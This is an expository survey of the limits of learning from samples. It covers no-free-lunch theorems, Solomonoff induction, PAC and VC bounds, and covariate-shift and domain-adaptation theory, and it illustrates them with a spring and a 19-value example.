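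In one example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit these observations. Of these, 19¹⁵, or about 15 quintillion, send 0 to 0, and exactly as many send it to each of the other 18 numbers.

The function x, which most people would guess, fits the data and sends 0 to 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits equally well because the product is zero at all three observed inputs, but it sends 0 to 9. Like the bump on the spring, the added product changes the function elsewhere without changing it at the observed inputs.

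Restricting the candidates to polynomials of degree three or less reduces their number to 130,321 but does not determine the output at 0. The ones that fit the data all have the form x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where c runs from 0 to 18, and each of these 19 functions sends 0 to a different output. Restricting the candidates to the 361 straight lines leaves only one that fits, x, which sends 0 to 0. But restricting them to the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also leaves only one that fits, and it sends 0 to 9.

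Learning theory supports choosing from a small class, because a function from a small class is less likely to fit the data by luck. But the theory doesn't identify which small class contains the target. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that the class of cubics may feel like cheating, since they built it from the answer they wanted. They then ask what, other than the reader's existing preference, makes the class of lines feel less tailored to the data. A general rule favouring low degree doesn't solve the problem, because it fails badly on other simple functions, such as rounding down to a multiple of ten.

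Holding back some examples as a test does not determine the outputs elsewhere either. Suppose someone draws functions at random from those that fit the training data, tries each on the held-out examples, and keeps the first that passes. The functions that pass are still split equally among the possible outputs at every input that was in neither set. Bayes' rule with an equal prior probability for every function gives the same result. After the three observations, each output at 0 still has probability 1/19.

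### Wolpert's theorem

The best-known results of this kind are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Looking back on them, Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that they concern off-training-set error, which is the error on inputs that do not occur in the training set. For a target f, a learned function h and a training set d, its simplest form is

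C(f, h, d) = P(h(x) ≠ f(x), given that x is not in d),

where x is an input drawn from some distribution. If all targets count equally, then

E(C | d, A) = E(C | d, B)

for every training set d and any two learning algorithms A and B. In the example with 19 outputs, every algorithm is wrong on 18 out of 19 unseen inputs on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the proof with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has data on six kinds. There are four possibilities for the other two, since each could be tasty or not. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, right about only one in two cases, and wrong about both in one case. Every learner's average error across the four cases is therefore a half.

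The result depends on how one measures error. With squared error in the 19-value example, always answering 9 gives an average error of 30, while always answering 0 gives 111. Some algorithms therefore beat others under that measure, but the advantage comes from staying near the middle of the range, not from the training data.

Wolpert's theorem applies to every unseen input, including those between samples. In the 19-value example, 9 lies between the observed inputs 8 and 11, and the functions that fit the data are divided among the possible outputs at 9 exactly as they are at 0. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust interpolation more than extrapolation. Learning theory has a similar result for error averaged over all inputs. If a class of functions has infinite VC dimension (roughly, it can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of inputs), no single number of examples is enough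 for every target in the class.

Extra data constrains the function differently inside and outside the sampled range once we make an assumption about the function. If the spring's length can change by at most 3 centimetres per kilogram, most of the targets in Wolpert's average are ruled out, and denser readings give ever tighter guarantees between 0 and 10 kilograms. The reading of 30 centimetres at 10 kilograms limits the length at 15 kilograms to between 15 and 45 centimetres, and more readings below 10 kilograms do not narrow that range.

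Wolpert weights all targets equally to find out what an algorithm's success depends on, without claiming that they really are equally likely. His main illustration is cross-validation. A scientist who uses it tries several algorithms on held-out parts of the data and keeps the one with the lowest error. Wolpert imagines a second scientist who keeps the one with the highest error, a method known as anti-cross-validation. By the theorem, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on as many targets as it loses to it, if one weights each win by its size. He grants that it is difficult to construct targets on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that hardly any scientist would choose it. But he argues that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about which targets occur, and that nobody has managed to write this assumption down.

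### The uniform average and its critics

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving all targets equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that weighting, the outputs at different inputs are independent, so even a million examples carry no information about the output at a new input. George Boole made a similar point in 1854, arguing that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws should not affect what anyone expects of future ones. On Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view, the theorem establishes only that all algorithms are equally useless when learning is impossible.

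Wolpert answered in the 1990s that a different weighting of the targets could just as well favour a rival algorithm, and that averaging over all possible weightings restores the equality. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the average over weightings needs a justification just as much as the average over targets did. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to whole learning situations. In their view, Wolpert has to defend his weighting, and he has not done so.

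Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection succeeds against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it doesn't affect the bump argument, which uses only two targets and no average. They also accept, without relying on an average, that every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. For example, a learner that answers 40 centimetres fails on the second spring, while one that always adds 20b(x) to the fitted line succeeds.

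They then point out that many standard methods take a model as well as data. A model is a set of candidate functions or a prior distribution over them. Fitting by least squares, for instance, requires someone to choose between straight lines and cubics. Theorists can prove that such a method does about as well as the chosen model allows, and in that sense cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation after all.

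Hume supposed that all induction relies on a single principle, the uniformity of nature. According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald follow here, Hume confused the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the claim that every induction needs the same one. For the spring, it is enough to defend the assumption that this piece of steel does not yield below 15 kilograms, which an engineer can investigate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the investigation will rest on further assumptions, so the demand for justification moves back a step rather than ending.

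On their account, then, the model has to be supplied along with the data. If the model contains only straight lines, the exact readings determine the length at 15 kilograms. If it also contains every sum of a straight line and a multiple of b, the readings no longer determine that length, and no reading below 10 kilograms indicates which of the two models to use.

### Structure in real data

Another reply is that the problems people care about are very unlike functions drawn at random from all possible ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure this difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs the data. A very short program can output a million ones, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. At most one in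 a million bit strings of a given length can be output by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string.

A classifier that predicts well can be used to compress a dataset's labels, because recording a label to which it gives probability p takes only about −log₂ p bits. The classifier itself must also be described, but with enough examples this adds little to the total. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of several datasets this way, including CIFAR-10. This rules out, with extremely high confidence, that those labels were drawn uniformly at random. They also prove that random labels cannot be compressed this way. For example, with a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 100,000 bits to describe almost certainly has a loss of at least 0.62 nats per label, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

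They argue that neural networks share this preference for simplicity. They arranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Language models also favoured simple number sequences, even before training.

This is strong evidence that Wolpert's average is a poor guide to practice. It is much weaker evidence about what happens outside the sampled region, because it concerns labels that somebody has already collected. Both spring formulas fit on one line, so both are highly compressible. A preference for compressible functions eliminates nearly all of the 288 quintillion candidates in the 19-value example, but it keeps both x and the cubic alternative. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish learning problems on which a learner generalises badly from out-of-distribution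 inputs on which a trained model fails, and their argument is about the learning problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the evidence but ask what simplicity is relative to and why it should continue to work. Goldblum and colleagues justify it only by its past success, which returns to the other half of Hume's fork because it assumes that what worked before will keep working.

### A preference for short programs

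In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact version of the preference for simplicity. His method predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. It gives every program in some programming language a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It predicts the next digit by taking a weighted average of all the programs' predictions, in which programs that have predicted well so far count for more.

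Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, defend Occam's razor as a bias that anyone can use on any problem. It favours structured problems over random ones but, in their view, favours no kind of structure over another. They add that a uniform weighting would absurdly make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

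Solomonoff's method comes with a guarantee that holds for every sequence. Let w be the weight of some predictor in the average, and let ν(x) be the probability that this predictor gives to the sequence x. The whole average gives x a probability ξ(x) of at least w·ν(x), because it includes that term and all the others are positive or zero. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w).

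The left side is the total loss of Solomonoff's method over the sequence, and log₂(1/w) is the length of the program. If a 200-bit program generates the sequence exactly, the program's loss is zero and the method's total loss is at most 200 bits, however long the sequence becomes. The method loses at least one bit each time it gives the true digit a probability of a half or less, so it can do this at most 200 times.

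The guarantee limits the total error but, as Lattimore and Hutter note, does not indicate when the errors will occur. It also requires the learner to find out the correct answer after every prediction. If an experimenter takes readings up to 10 kilograms and then keeps adding weight, the method may fail where the second spring departs from the line, but it can adapt afterwards. That does not help someone who needs to know the length at 15 kilograms before hanging the weight. The bound does not apply to an input that never comes up, because that input adds nothing to the total error.

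If the program for the second spring is 20 bits longer than the program for the first, Solomonoff's method gives odds of 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of the straight line. Readings up to 10 kilograms don't change these odds, because Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they give the observations different probabilities, and these two give the same probabilities throughout that range. Denser sampling there can eliminate other hypotheses, but the odds between these two still come from the choice of prior.

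Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the simplest function that fits is completely wrong. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that has the labels of the first eight strings has seen nothing but zeros. The simplest function that fits is probably the one that always returns 0, and it is wrong on every one of the other eight strings. If coin tosses had decided which labels the learner received, it would very likely have found the right rule. (With inputs this short, the choice of programming language still matters, but the example works in the same way with a thousand strings or more.)

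They also prove a bound for the learner that always picks the simplest function that fits. When the training inputs are a small random selection from a large and simply described set, the proportion of errors on the rest is at most roughly

2K/m,

where K is the complexity of the target in bits and m is the number of training examples. Leaving aside some constants, a target with a complexity of 500 bits and 100,000 examples give an error of at most 1 per cent. More data do help here, but only because the random selection covers the whole set of inputs. Without good training data, Lattimore and Hutter think it unlikely that even the best algorithm will perform well, although they are assuming that Solomonoff's prior is correct.

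### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why defenders of the method often treat this as harmless. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other by using a translator, so changing the language changes program lengths by at most a constant, the length of the translator. For two languages chosen in advance, this constant adds less per digit as the sequence grows.

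For any particular sequence, however, someone can choose a language that makes the difference as large as they like, as in Goodman's riddle. In a language with a single short command for 10 + 2x + 20b(x), the million-to-one odds could favour the second spring. More data would eventually outweigh a bad choice of language for most rival hypotheses, but it can't here, because no reading below 10 kilograms favours one spring over the other.

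The term "simple" is therefore less informative than it seems. Sterkenburg points out that every probability distribution corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor prefers simple sequences on some definition of simplicity. He also argues that the guarantee of long-run reliability for Solomonoff's method comes from giving every computable predictor some positive weight, not from giving shorter programs more weight.

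Nobody can run the method either, because it is not computable. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method can replace it and learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit that the predictor gives a probability of a half or less. The predictor fails on this sequence at every step. But the sequence is computable, so another program predicts it perfectly. So any system we can build has patterns it will never learn, even with unlimited data and immediate feedback.

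Some researchers think that large neural networks approximate Solomonoff's method. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that small networks with random parameters compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, as measured by a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg considers this a useful finding about those networks' inductive bias, but not a sign that they are approaching a universal standard, since any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's with a suitable choice of language and time limit. He would rather ask which kinds of data the networks' bias is appropriate for.

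### Can past problems justify the bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to any defence of the ordinary choice of language, or the ordinary preference for straight lines, based on how often they have worked. Suppose a learner has solved many problems and knows the complete target function in each. If every possible function has a number, the series of problems is itself a function from a problem's position to the number of its target, and the next problem is an unseen input. The possible continuations split equally over all the functions that could come next. With 19 inputs and 19 outputs, there are 19¹⁹ such functions, or about 2 × 10²⁴.

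Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution. They imagine a population of creatures that each compute a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives if it returns that number unchanged. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors return those three correctly. If the original population contained all functions equally, only one survivor in 19 returns a new number correctly on the fourth day. Natural selection improves on chance only if some functions were more common than others in the original population. Ebtekar and colleagues think some were, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

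The argument also applies to networks trained on artificial data from random short programs. Other researchers have used such data to teach networks something like Solomonoff's method, and the networks performed well on new sequences. But many functions fit the artificial data and behave arbitrarily elsewhere, so Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the data alone cannot explain the networks' success. The network's design or the training procedure must already have favoured suitable functions.

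Their own defence of simplicity gives up the search for an absolute definition of it. They favour functions that are accessible from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning all the information it already has. They measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. For a person with no other resources, the shortest instruction for retrieving the text of *Hamlet* may be the text itself, while on a computer with an internet connection, one short command is enough.

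This gives them an answer to the rival function in the 19-value example. A learner can easily settle on the function x after the first observation, that 4 goes to 4. But nobody can single out the cubic rival before all three observations are in, because that would require knowing them in advance.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's method, given everything available at the learner's vantage point, has a total loss close to or lower than that of any other predictor. Apart from a constant, another predictor can do better by at most the number of bits of information its code contains about the data missing from that vantage point. They also prove that no short program can create such information. No realistic alternative is therefore substantially better, although they say they cannot be sure the method will predict accurately. Like Solomonoff's original guarantee, theirs concerns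 total loss on data that actually arrive.

For the spring, the useful outside information might be an engineering handbook that lists the elastic limits of different steels. Those figures come from loading other pieces of steel until they yielded. Applying them to this spring assumes that its steel behaves as the tested pieces did, and the readings up to 10 kilograms cannot confirm that it will do so at 15.

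## What do sample-complexity guarantees promise, and for which inputs?

Learning theory nevertheless has many theorems on how many examples are enough. They are consistent with the counting argument because they assume that the target belongs to a restricted class of functions and measure error on inputs from the same distribution as the training examples.

### Probably approximately correct learning

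Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, introduced the framework that most of these theorems use. He explains part of the idea with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles. Suppose there are ten types of marble, and someone draws marbles at random to find out which types the urn contains. A type that makes up one marble in a billion will probably never turn up, so no reasonable number of draws guarantees a complete list. But by Valiant's formula, whatever the proportions of the ten types, about 2,900 draws give a probability of more than 99 per cent that the types not yet drawn make up less than 1 per cent of the marbles.

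Theorists call a guarantee of this form probably approximately correct, or PAC. The error is the probability that the learned function is wrong on a new input from the training distribution, and epsilon (ε) is the largest acceptable error. Delta (δ) is the largest acceptable probability that the error will exceed ε because the random training sample is unrepresentative. If ε and δ are both 0.01 and a thousand laboratories each train on their own sample, we would expect at most about ten to get a function that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of new inputs. We cannot tell from the guarantee which laboratories those are, or which inputs the other functions get wrong.

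### The bound for a finite class

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class H of candidate functions that contains the target, and returns any candidate that fits all m training examples. Take a candidate whose error is greater than ε. It agrees with the target on a random input with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, where |H| is the size of the class, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This is no larger than δ if

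m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) proves this for any distribution of inputs. The formula includes neither the distribution nor the number of possible inputs.

If every candidate has a 100-bit description, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and ln|H| is 69.3. With ε and δ both at 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so about 7,400 examples are enough. Reducing ε to 0.001 requires ten times as many, or about 74,000. Reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million adds only about 920 examples to the original 7,400. These figures assume that some candidate fits the data exactly. If noise or a badly chosen class prevents that, the bounds that Blumer and colleagues cite for linear boundaries grow with 1/ε², so reducing ε tenfold requires roughly a hundred times as many examples.

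Finding the right function may take too much computation, even with enough examples to identify it. Valiant points out that a secure cipher is easy to compute but infeasible to learn, even for an attacker who chooses which messages to encode. A cipher with a 100-bit key has 2¹⁰⁰ candidate functions, so 7,400 examples would be enough to identify a good one, but the search might take longer than the age of the universe.

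### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The finite bound is useless for an infinite class, such as all intervals on a line. For such a class, the relevant measure is how many different patterns of labels it can produce. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

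For example, suppose each function outputs yes inside some interval and no outside it. An interval can contain both of two distinct points, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters them. No interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2. It is 2s for unions of up to s intervals and n + 1 for linear boundaries in n dimensions.

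Blumer and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d, any learner that returns a function from the class that fits the data needs at most

m = max( (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For intervals with ε and δ at 0.01, this is about 16,600. A bound this general can be far from the best for a particular learner. A learner that returns the interval from the smallest to the largest "yes" example needs only about 1,060 examples, by an argument that Blumer and colleagues give for rectangles. It errs only near the two ends of the true interval, and it has an error of at most ε as soon as one example has landed in each end piece of probability ε/2. There is also a limit in the other direction. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, prove that every learner needs a number of examples of order (1/ε)·ln(1/δ)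 + d/ε to succeed on all distributions.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough for every distribution. For any m, the class shatters some set of 2m inputs, which means that every labelling of them is possible. Suppose the distribution gives each of these inputs the same probability. After m examples, at least half of them are still unseen, and whatever the learner answers at an unseen input is wrong for half of the labellings. The learner's average error over all labellings is therefore at least 1/4, so some labelling gives it an expected error of at least 1/4. Because an error can't exceed 1, the error on that labelling is greater than 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof of a closely related theorem, that every learning algorithm for yes-or-no problems fails on some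 distribution.

Wolpert averages over all targets, counts only errors on unseen inputs, and concludes that all algorithms have the same average error. The VC theorem covers errors on all inputs, seen or not, and shows that each learner has a bad case for each sample size. Its proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to equal weighting doesn't affect it. Unlike Wolpert's result, the VC theorem does not apply to classes of finite VC dimension.

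The theorem doesn't rule out learners that succeed eventually. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, but if the target consists of five intervals, a learner restricted to unions of up to five needs at most about 83,000 examples at the same ε and δ. The number needed depends on the target, so no one can set it in advance without knowing how many intervals there are. Fixing the distribution can also help. If only ten different inputs ever occur, a learner can see them all. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, notes that Benedek and Itai found a separate condition for learning under one fixed distribution.

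Bounds based on the size of the class are of little use for large neural networks. At ε = 0.01, each extra bit in a candidate's description adds about 69 examples to the finite-class bound, so a network with a billion 16-bit parameters would need about 1.1 trillion examples. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, argue that such bounds fail to explain why very large networks work well on new data. Their bound on the gap between training error and true error does not depend on the network's size. It depends on the Rényi entropy of the data, which measures how evenly the distribution spreads over the possible examples. If it spreads evenly over N examples, the learner needs on the order of N training examples, while a more concentrated distribution requires fewer. They prove that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. But they too measure the true error under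 the distribution that supplied the training data.

### One distribution for training and use

The proof for finite classes works because a bad candidate probably errs on at least one input in the sample, which rules it out. An input that cannot occur in training cannot rule out any candidate, and errors on it do not count towards ε.

Suppose a learner must predict whether a load will leave a spring permanently stretched. Each candidate function has a limit between 0 and 20 kilograms and predicts damage above that limit. Training loads are drawn at random from between 0 and 10 kilograms, and the spring recovers from all of them because its true limit is 10.5 kilograms. The candidates with limits of 10.5 and 20 kilograms both have zero error under the training distribution. A learner that returns either one satisfies the PAC guarantee for every ε and δ, but the first predicts damage at 15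 kilograms and the second does not.

However, training on the test distribution is not always best. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that learners with limited computing time can learn some classes from a different training distribution but not from the test distribution itself. Choosing the training inputs deliberately can therefore help, provided that someone knows which ones to choose.

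### What survives a shift

Suppose the distribution changes but the correct output for each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Let P be the old distribution, S its support and Q the new distribution. Suppose that on S the new distribution is at most B times as dense as the old one, and that it puts a probability of p outside S. If E is the set of inputs on which the learned function is wrong, and P(E) is at most ε, then

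Q(E) = Q(E inside S) + Q(E outside S) ≤ B·P(E) + p ≤ Bε + p.

For example, suppose 2 per cent of the patients in a hospital's training data are elderly and the rest are younger adults. In use, 10 per cent of patients are elderly and another 10 per cent are children, who were absent from the training data. Elderly patients are five times as common in use as in training, so B is 5, and the children make p equal to 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

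The actual error can be that high. A 1 per cent training error could consist of wrong answers for half of the elderly patients. The same mistakes would affect 5 per cent of patients in use, and the system might also be wrong about every child. Unlimited data from the old distribution would reduce ε to zero, but the bound would fall only to 0.10.

A learner might classify the children correctly by luck, but no learner can do so for every possible target. As with the two springs, two targets that agree on adults but give opposite yes-or-no answers for every child produce the same training data. For at least one of these targets, the learner therefore misclassifies, on average, children amounting to at least 5 per cent of all patients.

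More data help inside the support, but the number of examples needed grows with B. To reduce Bε to 0.01 when B is 5, the learner needs an ε of 0.002, which takes about 37,000 examples for the class of 2¹⁰⁰ functions instead of 7,400. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) finds a similar increase for learners that receive labels for only one class, and proves a nearly matching lower bound, so the extra factor is not just a weakness of the proof. If elderly patients were one in a million in training instead of one in fifty, B would be 100,000 and the learner would need about 740 million examples. An input can therefore lie inside the support and still be too rare in training for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

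Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, set p to zero in the inequality to show that every efficiently learnable class stays efficiently learnable when the density ratio is bounded. They present this as a reply to a result by Ben-David and Urner, which others had read as showing that learning under covariate shift is hard in general. In that result, the new distribution is at most twice as dense as the old one, yet some problems with 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs need about 10¹⁵ examples. Pagnoni and colleagues answer that the labels in the hard problem are effectively random, so the learner does badly even without a shift. The inequality doesn't help there because ε never becomes small.

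*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound for weighted votes among many classifiers, and it also has a separate term for inputs outside the old support. The first of its three terms is half the rate at which the voters disagree on new inputs, which anyone can measure without knowing the correct answers. The second is the rate at which pairs of voters are both wrong on the old data, adjusted by a measure of the density ratio. The third covers the inputs outside the support, where Germain and colleagues assume the worst possible error, and is at most p.

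### The domain-adaptation bound

The density ratio is hard to estimate from samples, and so are general measures of the distance between two distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid this problem by considering only differences that matter to the candidate functions. They also allow the correct answers themselves to change. For any function h in the class H, their bound is

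new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½d + λ.

Ordinary training reduces the old error. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of candidates, between how often the pair disagrees under the old distribution and how often it disagrees under the new one. Estimating d requires inputs from both distributions but no correct answers. For a class with a VC dimension of 1, δ at 0.01 and 100,000 inputs from each distribution, the allowance for sampling error is less than 0.1. The last term, λ, is the smallest total of old and new error that any single candidate achieves. Measuring it requires correct answers for new inputs, which the learner lacks.

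To prove the bound, let h* be the candidate that achieves λ. The new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on new inputs. That rate is at most ½d more than their rate of disagreement on old inputs, which is at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*. The old and new errors of h* add up to λ, which gives the bound.

In the spring problem, suppose the old loads are spread evenly from 0 to 10 kilograms and the new ones evenly from 0 to 15. Two candidates differ on the loads between their limits. The candidates with limits of 10 and 15 differ on none of the old loads and a third of the new ones. No other pair has a larger gap between these two fractions, so ½d is 1/3. The true limit is among the candidates, so λ is zero. The new error is therefore at most the old error plus 1/3, and it can come arbitrarily close to that bound if the true limit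 is just above 10 and the learner chooses 20.

The bound can also be too pessimistic. If we know the limit is below 10 kilograms, all remaining candidates agree on loads above 10, and more data reduce the error on new loads to zero. But ½d is still 1/3, because the candidates with limits of 0 and 10 disagree on all the old loads and on only two thirds of the new ones. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove that the learner will fail.

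### The impossibility theorems

Covariate shift is the most common assumption in this field, but it cannot replace any of the other conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this even for a learner that also receives unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new distribution.

One of their constructions alternates old and new inputs. Suppose the old inputs are the odd thousandths between 0 and 1, all labelled no, and the new inputs are the even thousandths, all labelled yes. No input has two labels, so covariate shift holds. If the candidates switch once from yes to no, two of them disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost the same share of old and new inputs, so the divergence is tiny. But a learner trained on the old inputs will answer no almost everywhere and be wrong about nearly every new input. The bound still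 holds, because no candidate does well on both sets, so λ is close to 1. Marcus's network, which learned from even numbers and failed on odd ones, faced a similar arrangement.

A small λ is not enough either if the divergence is large. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label no between 0.7 and 0.9 and yes elsewhere, and the new inputs all lie above 0.9. The candidate that fits the old data best switches from yes to no at 0.7, so it answers no for every new input. A popular remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. This reduces the new error from 100 per cent to zero if the correct answer for the new inputs is still yes, but raises it from zero to 100 per cent if the correct answer is no. The training data and the unlabelled new inputs are the same in both cases. The second case violates the covariate-shift assumption, but putting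 old and new inputs at alternating points above 0.9 restores it.

The general proofs apply the two-spring argument to two labellings that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one. For any learner and any sample sizes, the learner has an error of at least 1/2 on the new inputs, with probability at least 1/2, under at least one of the labellings.

The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues shows that if the divergence and λ are both small, a learner's error on the new inputs will not be much higher than on the training distribution. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) notes that the dependence on λ is unavoidable without correct answers for the new inputs, although a learner may be allowed to reject a harmful shift instead of answering.

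### Recent rates under covariate shift

Recent work measures how quickly learning slows as training inputs become scarce where new inputs occur. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) points out that, without a strong assumption about the form of the target function, training examples help at a new input only if some of them lie close to it.

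*Synergistic Learning in Domain Adaptation with a Known Link* (2026) calculates how quickly error falls with more training data when there is one input variable and the training density drops to zero at a single point. Suppose the share of training inputs within a distance x of that point is proportional to x^a, while new inputs are as common there as elsewhere. For a target with two bounded derivatives, the mean squared error falls at the usual rate if a is less than 2.25. If a is 10, halving the error takes about seven times as much training data, compared with 2.4 times at the usual rate.

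A few new examples can then help more than many old ones. Suppose there are a million old examples and a is still 10. Ignoring constants, the paper's formulas imply that new examples with correct answers begin to improve the rate once there are about 140 of them, and that about 480 alone do as well as the million old ones. The old examples remain useful away from the sparse point until there are about a million new ones. Combining the two sources does not always help this much. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) identifies conditions under which the best rate is essentially that of the better of two learners, one trained only on old data and the other only on new data.

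Inside the sampled region, a smoother target greatly reduced the amount of data needed. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that when the old distribution covers the new one poorly, smoothness can't make up for it in estimating an average over the new distribution, no matter how many bounded derivatives the target has.

Knowing how the distribution will change can help where smoothness does not. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies shifts that the deployed model causes, as when applicants alter their applications to suit a bank's scoring rule. If the learner knows the form of this reaction, it can use data collected before the shift to estimate the error after it. The paper shows that every PAC-learnable class remains learnable under the kinds of reaction it considers.

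## Which assumptions let samples settle the rest?

Knowing how a shift arises can make old data sufficient for new conditions. Assumptions about the target itself can do more, since some of them let samples from a small region determine the target far beyond it. These assumptions differ in how far they reach, how accurate the samples must be, and whether samples from inside the region could ever show them to be false.

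### A known straight line

Suppose we know that the target is a straight line, and we have n readings at inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The best-fitting line can be wrong in its height and in its slope. Its height in the middle has a standard error of s/√n. Its slope has a standard error of s·√(3/n), because the average squared input is 1/3, and the slope's error has x times as much effect at x as at 1. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the standard error of the line at x is

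s·√((1 + 3x²)/n).

At x = 10, the standard error is about 17s/√n. That is 1.7 times the noise in a single reading with 100 readings, and 0.17 times with 10,000. Denser sampling can therefore determine the value at 10 to any desired precision, although no sample is near it. Wider coverage achieves the same precision with fewer readings. A hundred readings spread between −5 and 5 give a standard error of 0.36s, which would take about 2,300 readings between −1 and 1.

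Now let s be 1 and suppose the truth is the line plus 0.01x³. The extra term is at most 0.01 inside the region, a hundredth of the noise in one reading, but it is 10 at x = 10. The best-fitting line absorbs a little of it as extra slope. As n grows, the standard error of the line's prediction at x = 10 shrinks, but the prediction settles 9.94 below the truth. With 10,000 readings, a learner who assumes the truth is a line reports a standard error of 0.17 and is wrong by almost 60 times that.

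Enough readings could reveal this particular mistake. The standard error of a fitted cubic coefficient is about 6.6/√n, so detecting a coefficient of 0.01 at two standard errors from zero takes about 1.75 million readings. A cautious learner might include quadratic and cubic terms from the start. With 10,000 readings, that raises the standard error of the prediction at 10 from 0.17 to 66, and reducing it to 0.17 again would take about 144,000 times as many readings. Even that many readings could not reveal a departure that begins only beyond 1, like the bump that separates the two springs.

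### Analytic functions

A weaker assumption than a fixed formula is that the target is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. This assumption still excludes the second spring. Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are analytic, and so are their sums and products.

If we know an analytic function exactly on an interval, however short, we know it everywhere that it continues analytically. The exact values near a point give all the derivatives there, and the derivatives give the Taylor series. That series may hold some way past the end of the interval. A new series around a point near its limit can reach further, and so on in a chain, a method that goes back to Karl Weierstrass in the nineteenth century. (Finitely many exact values are not enough, because we can always add a polynomial that is zero at all of them.)

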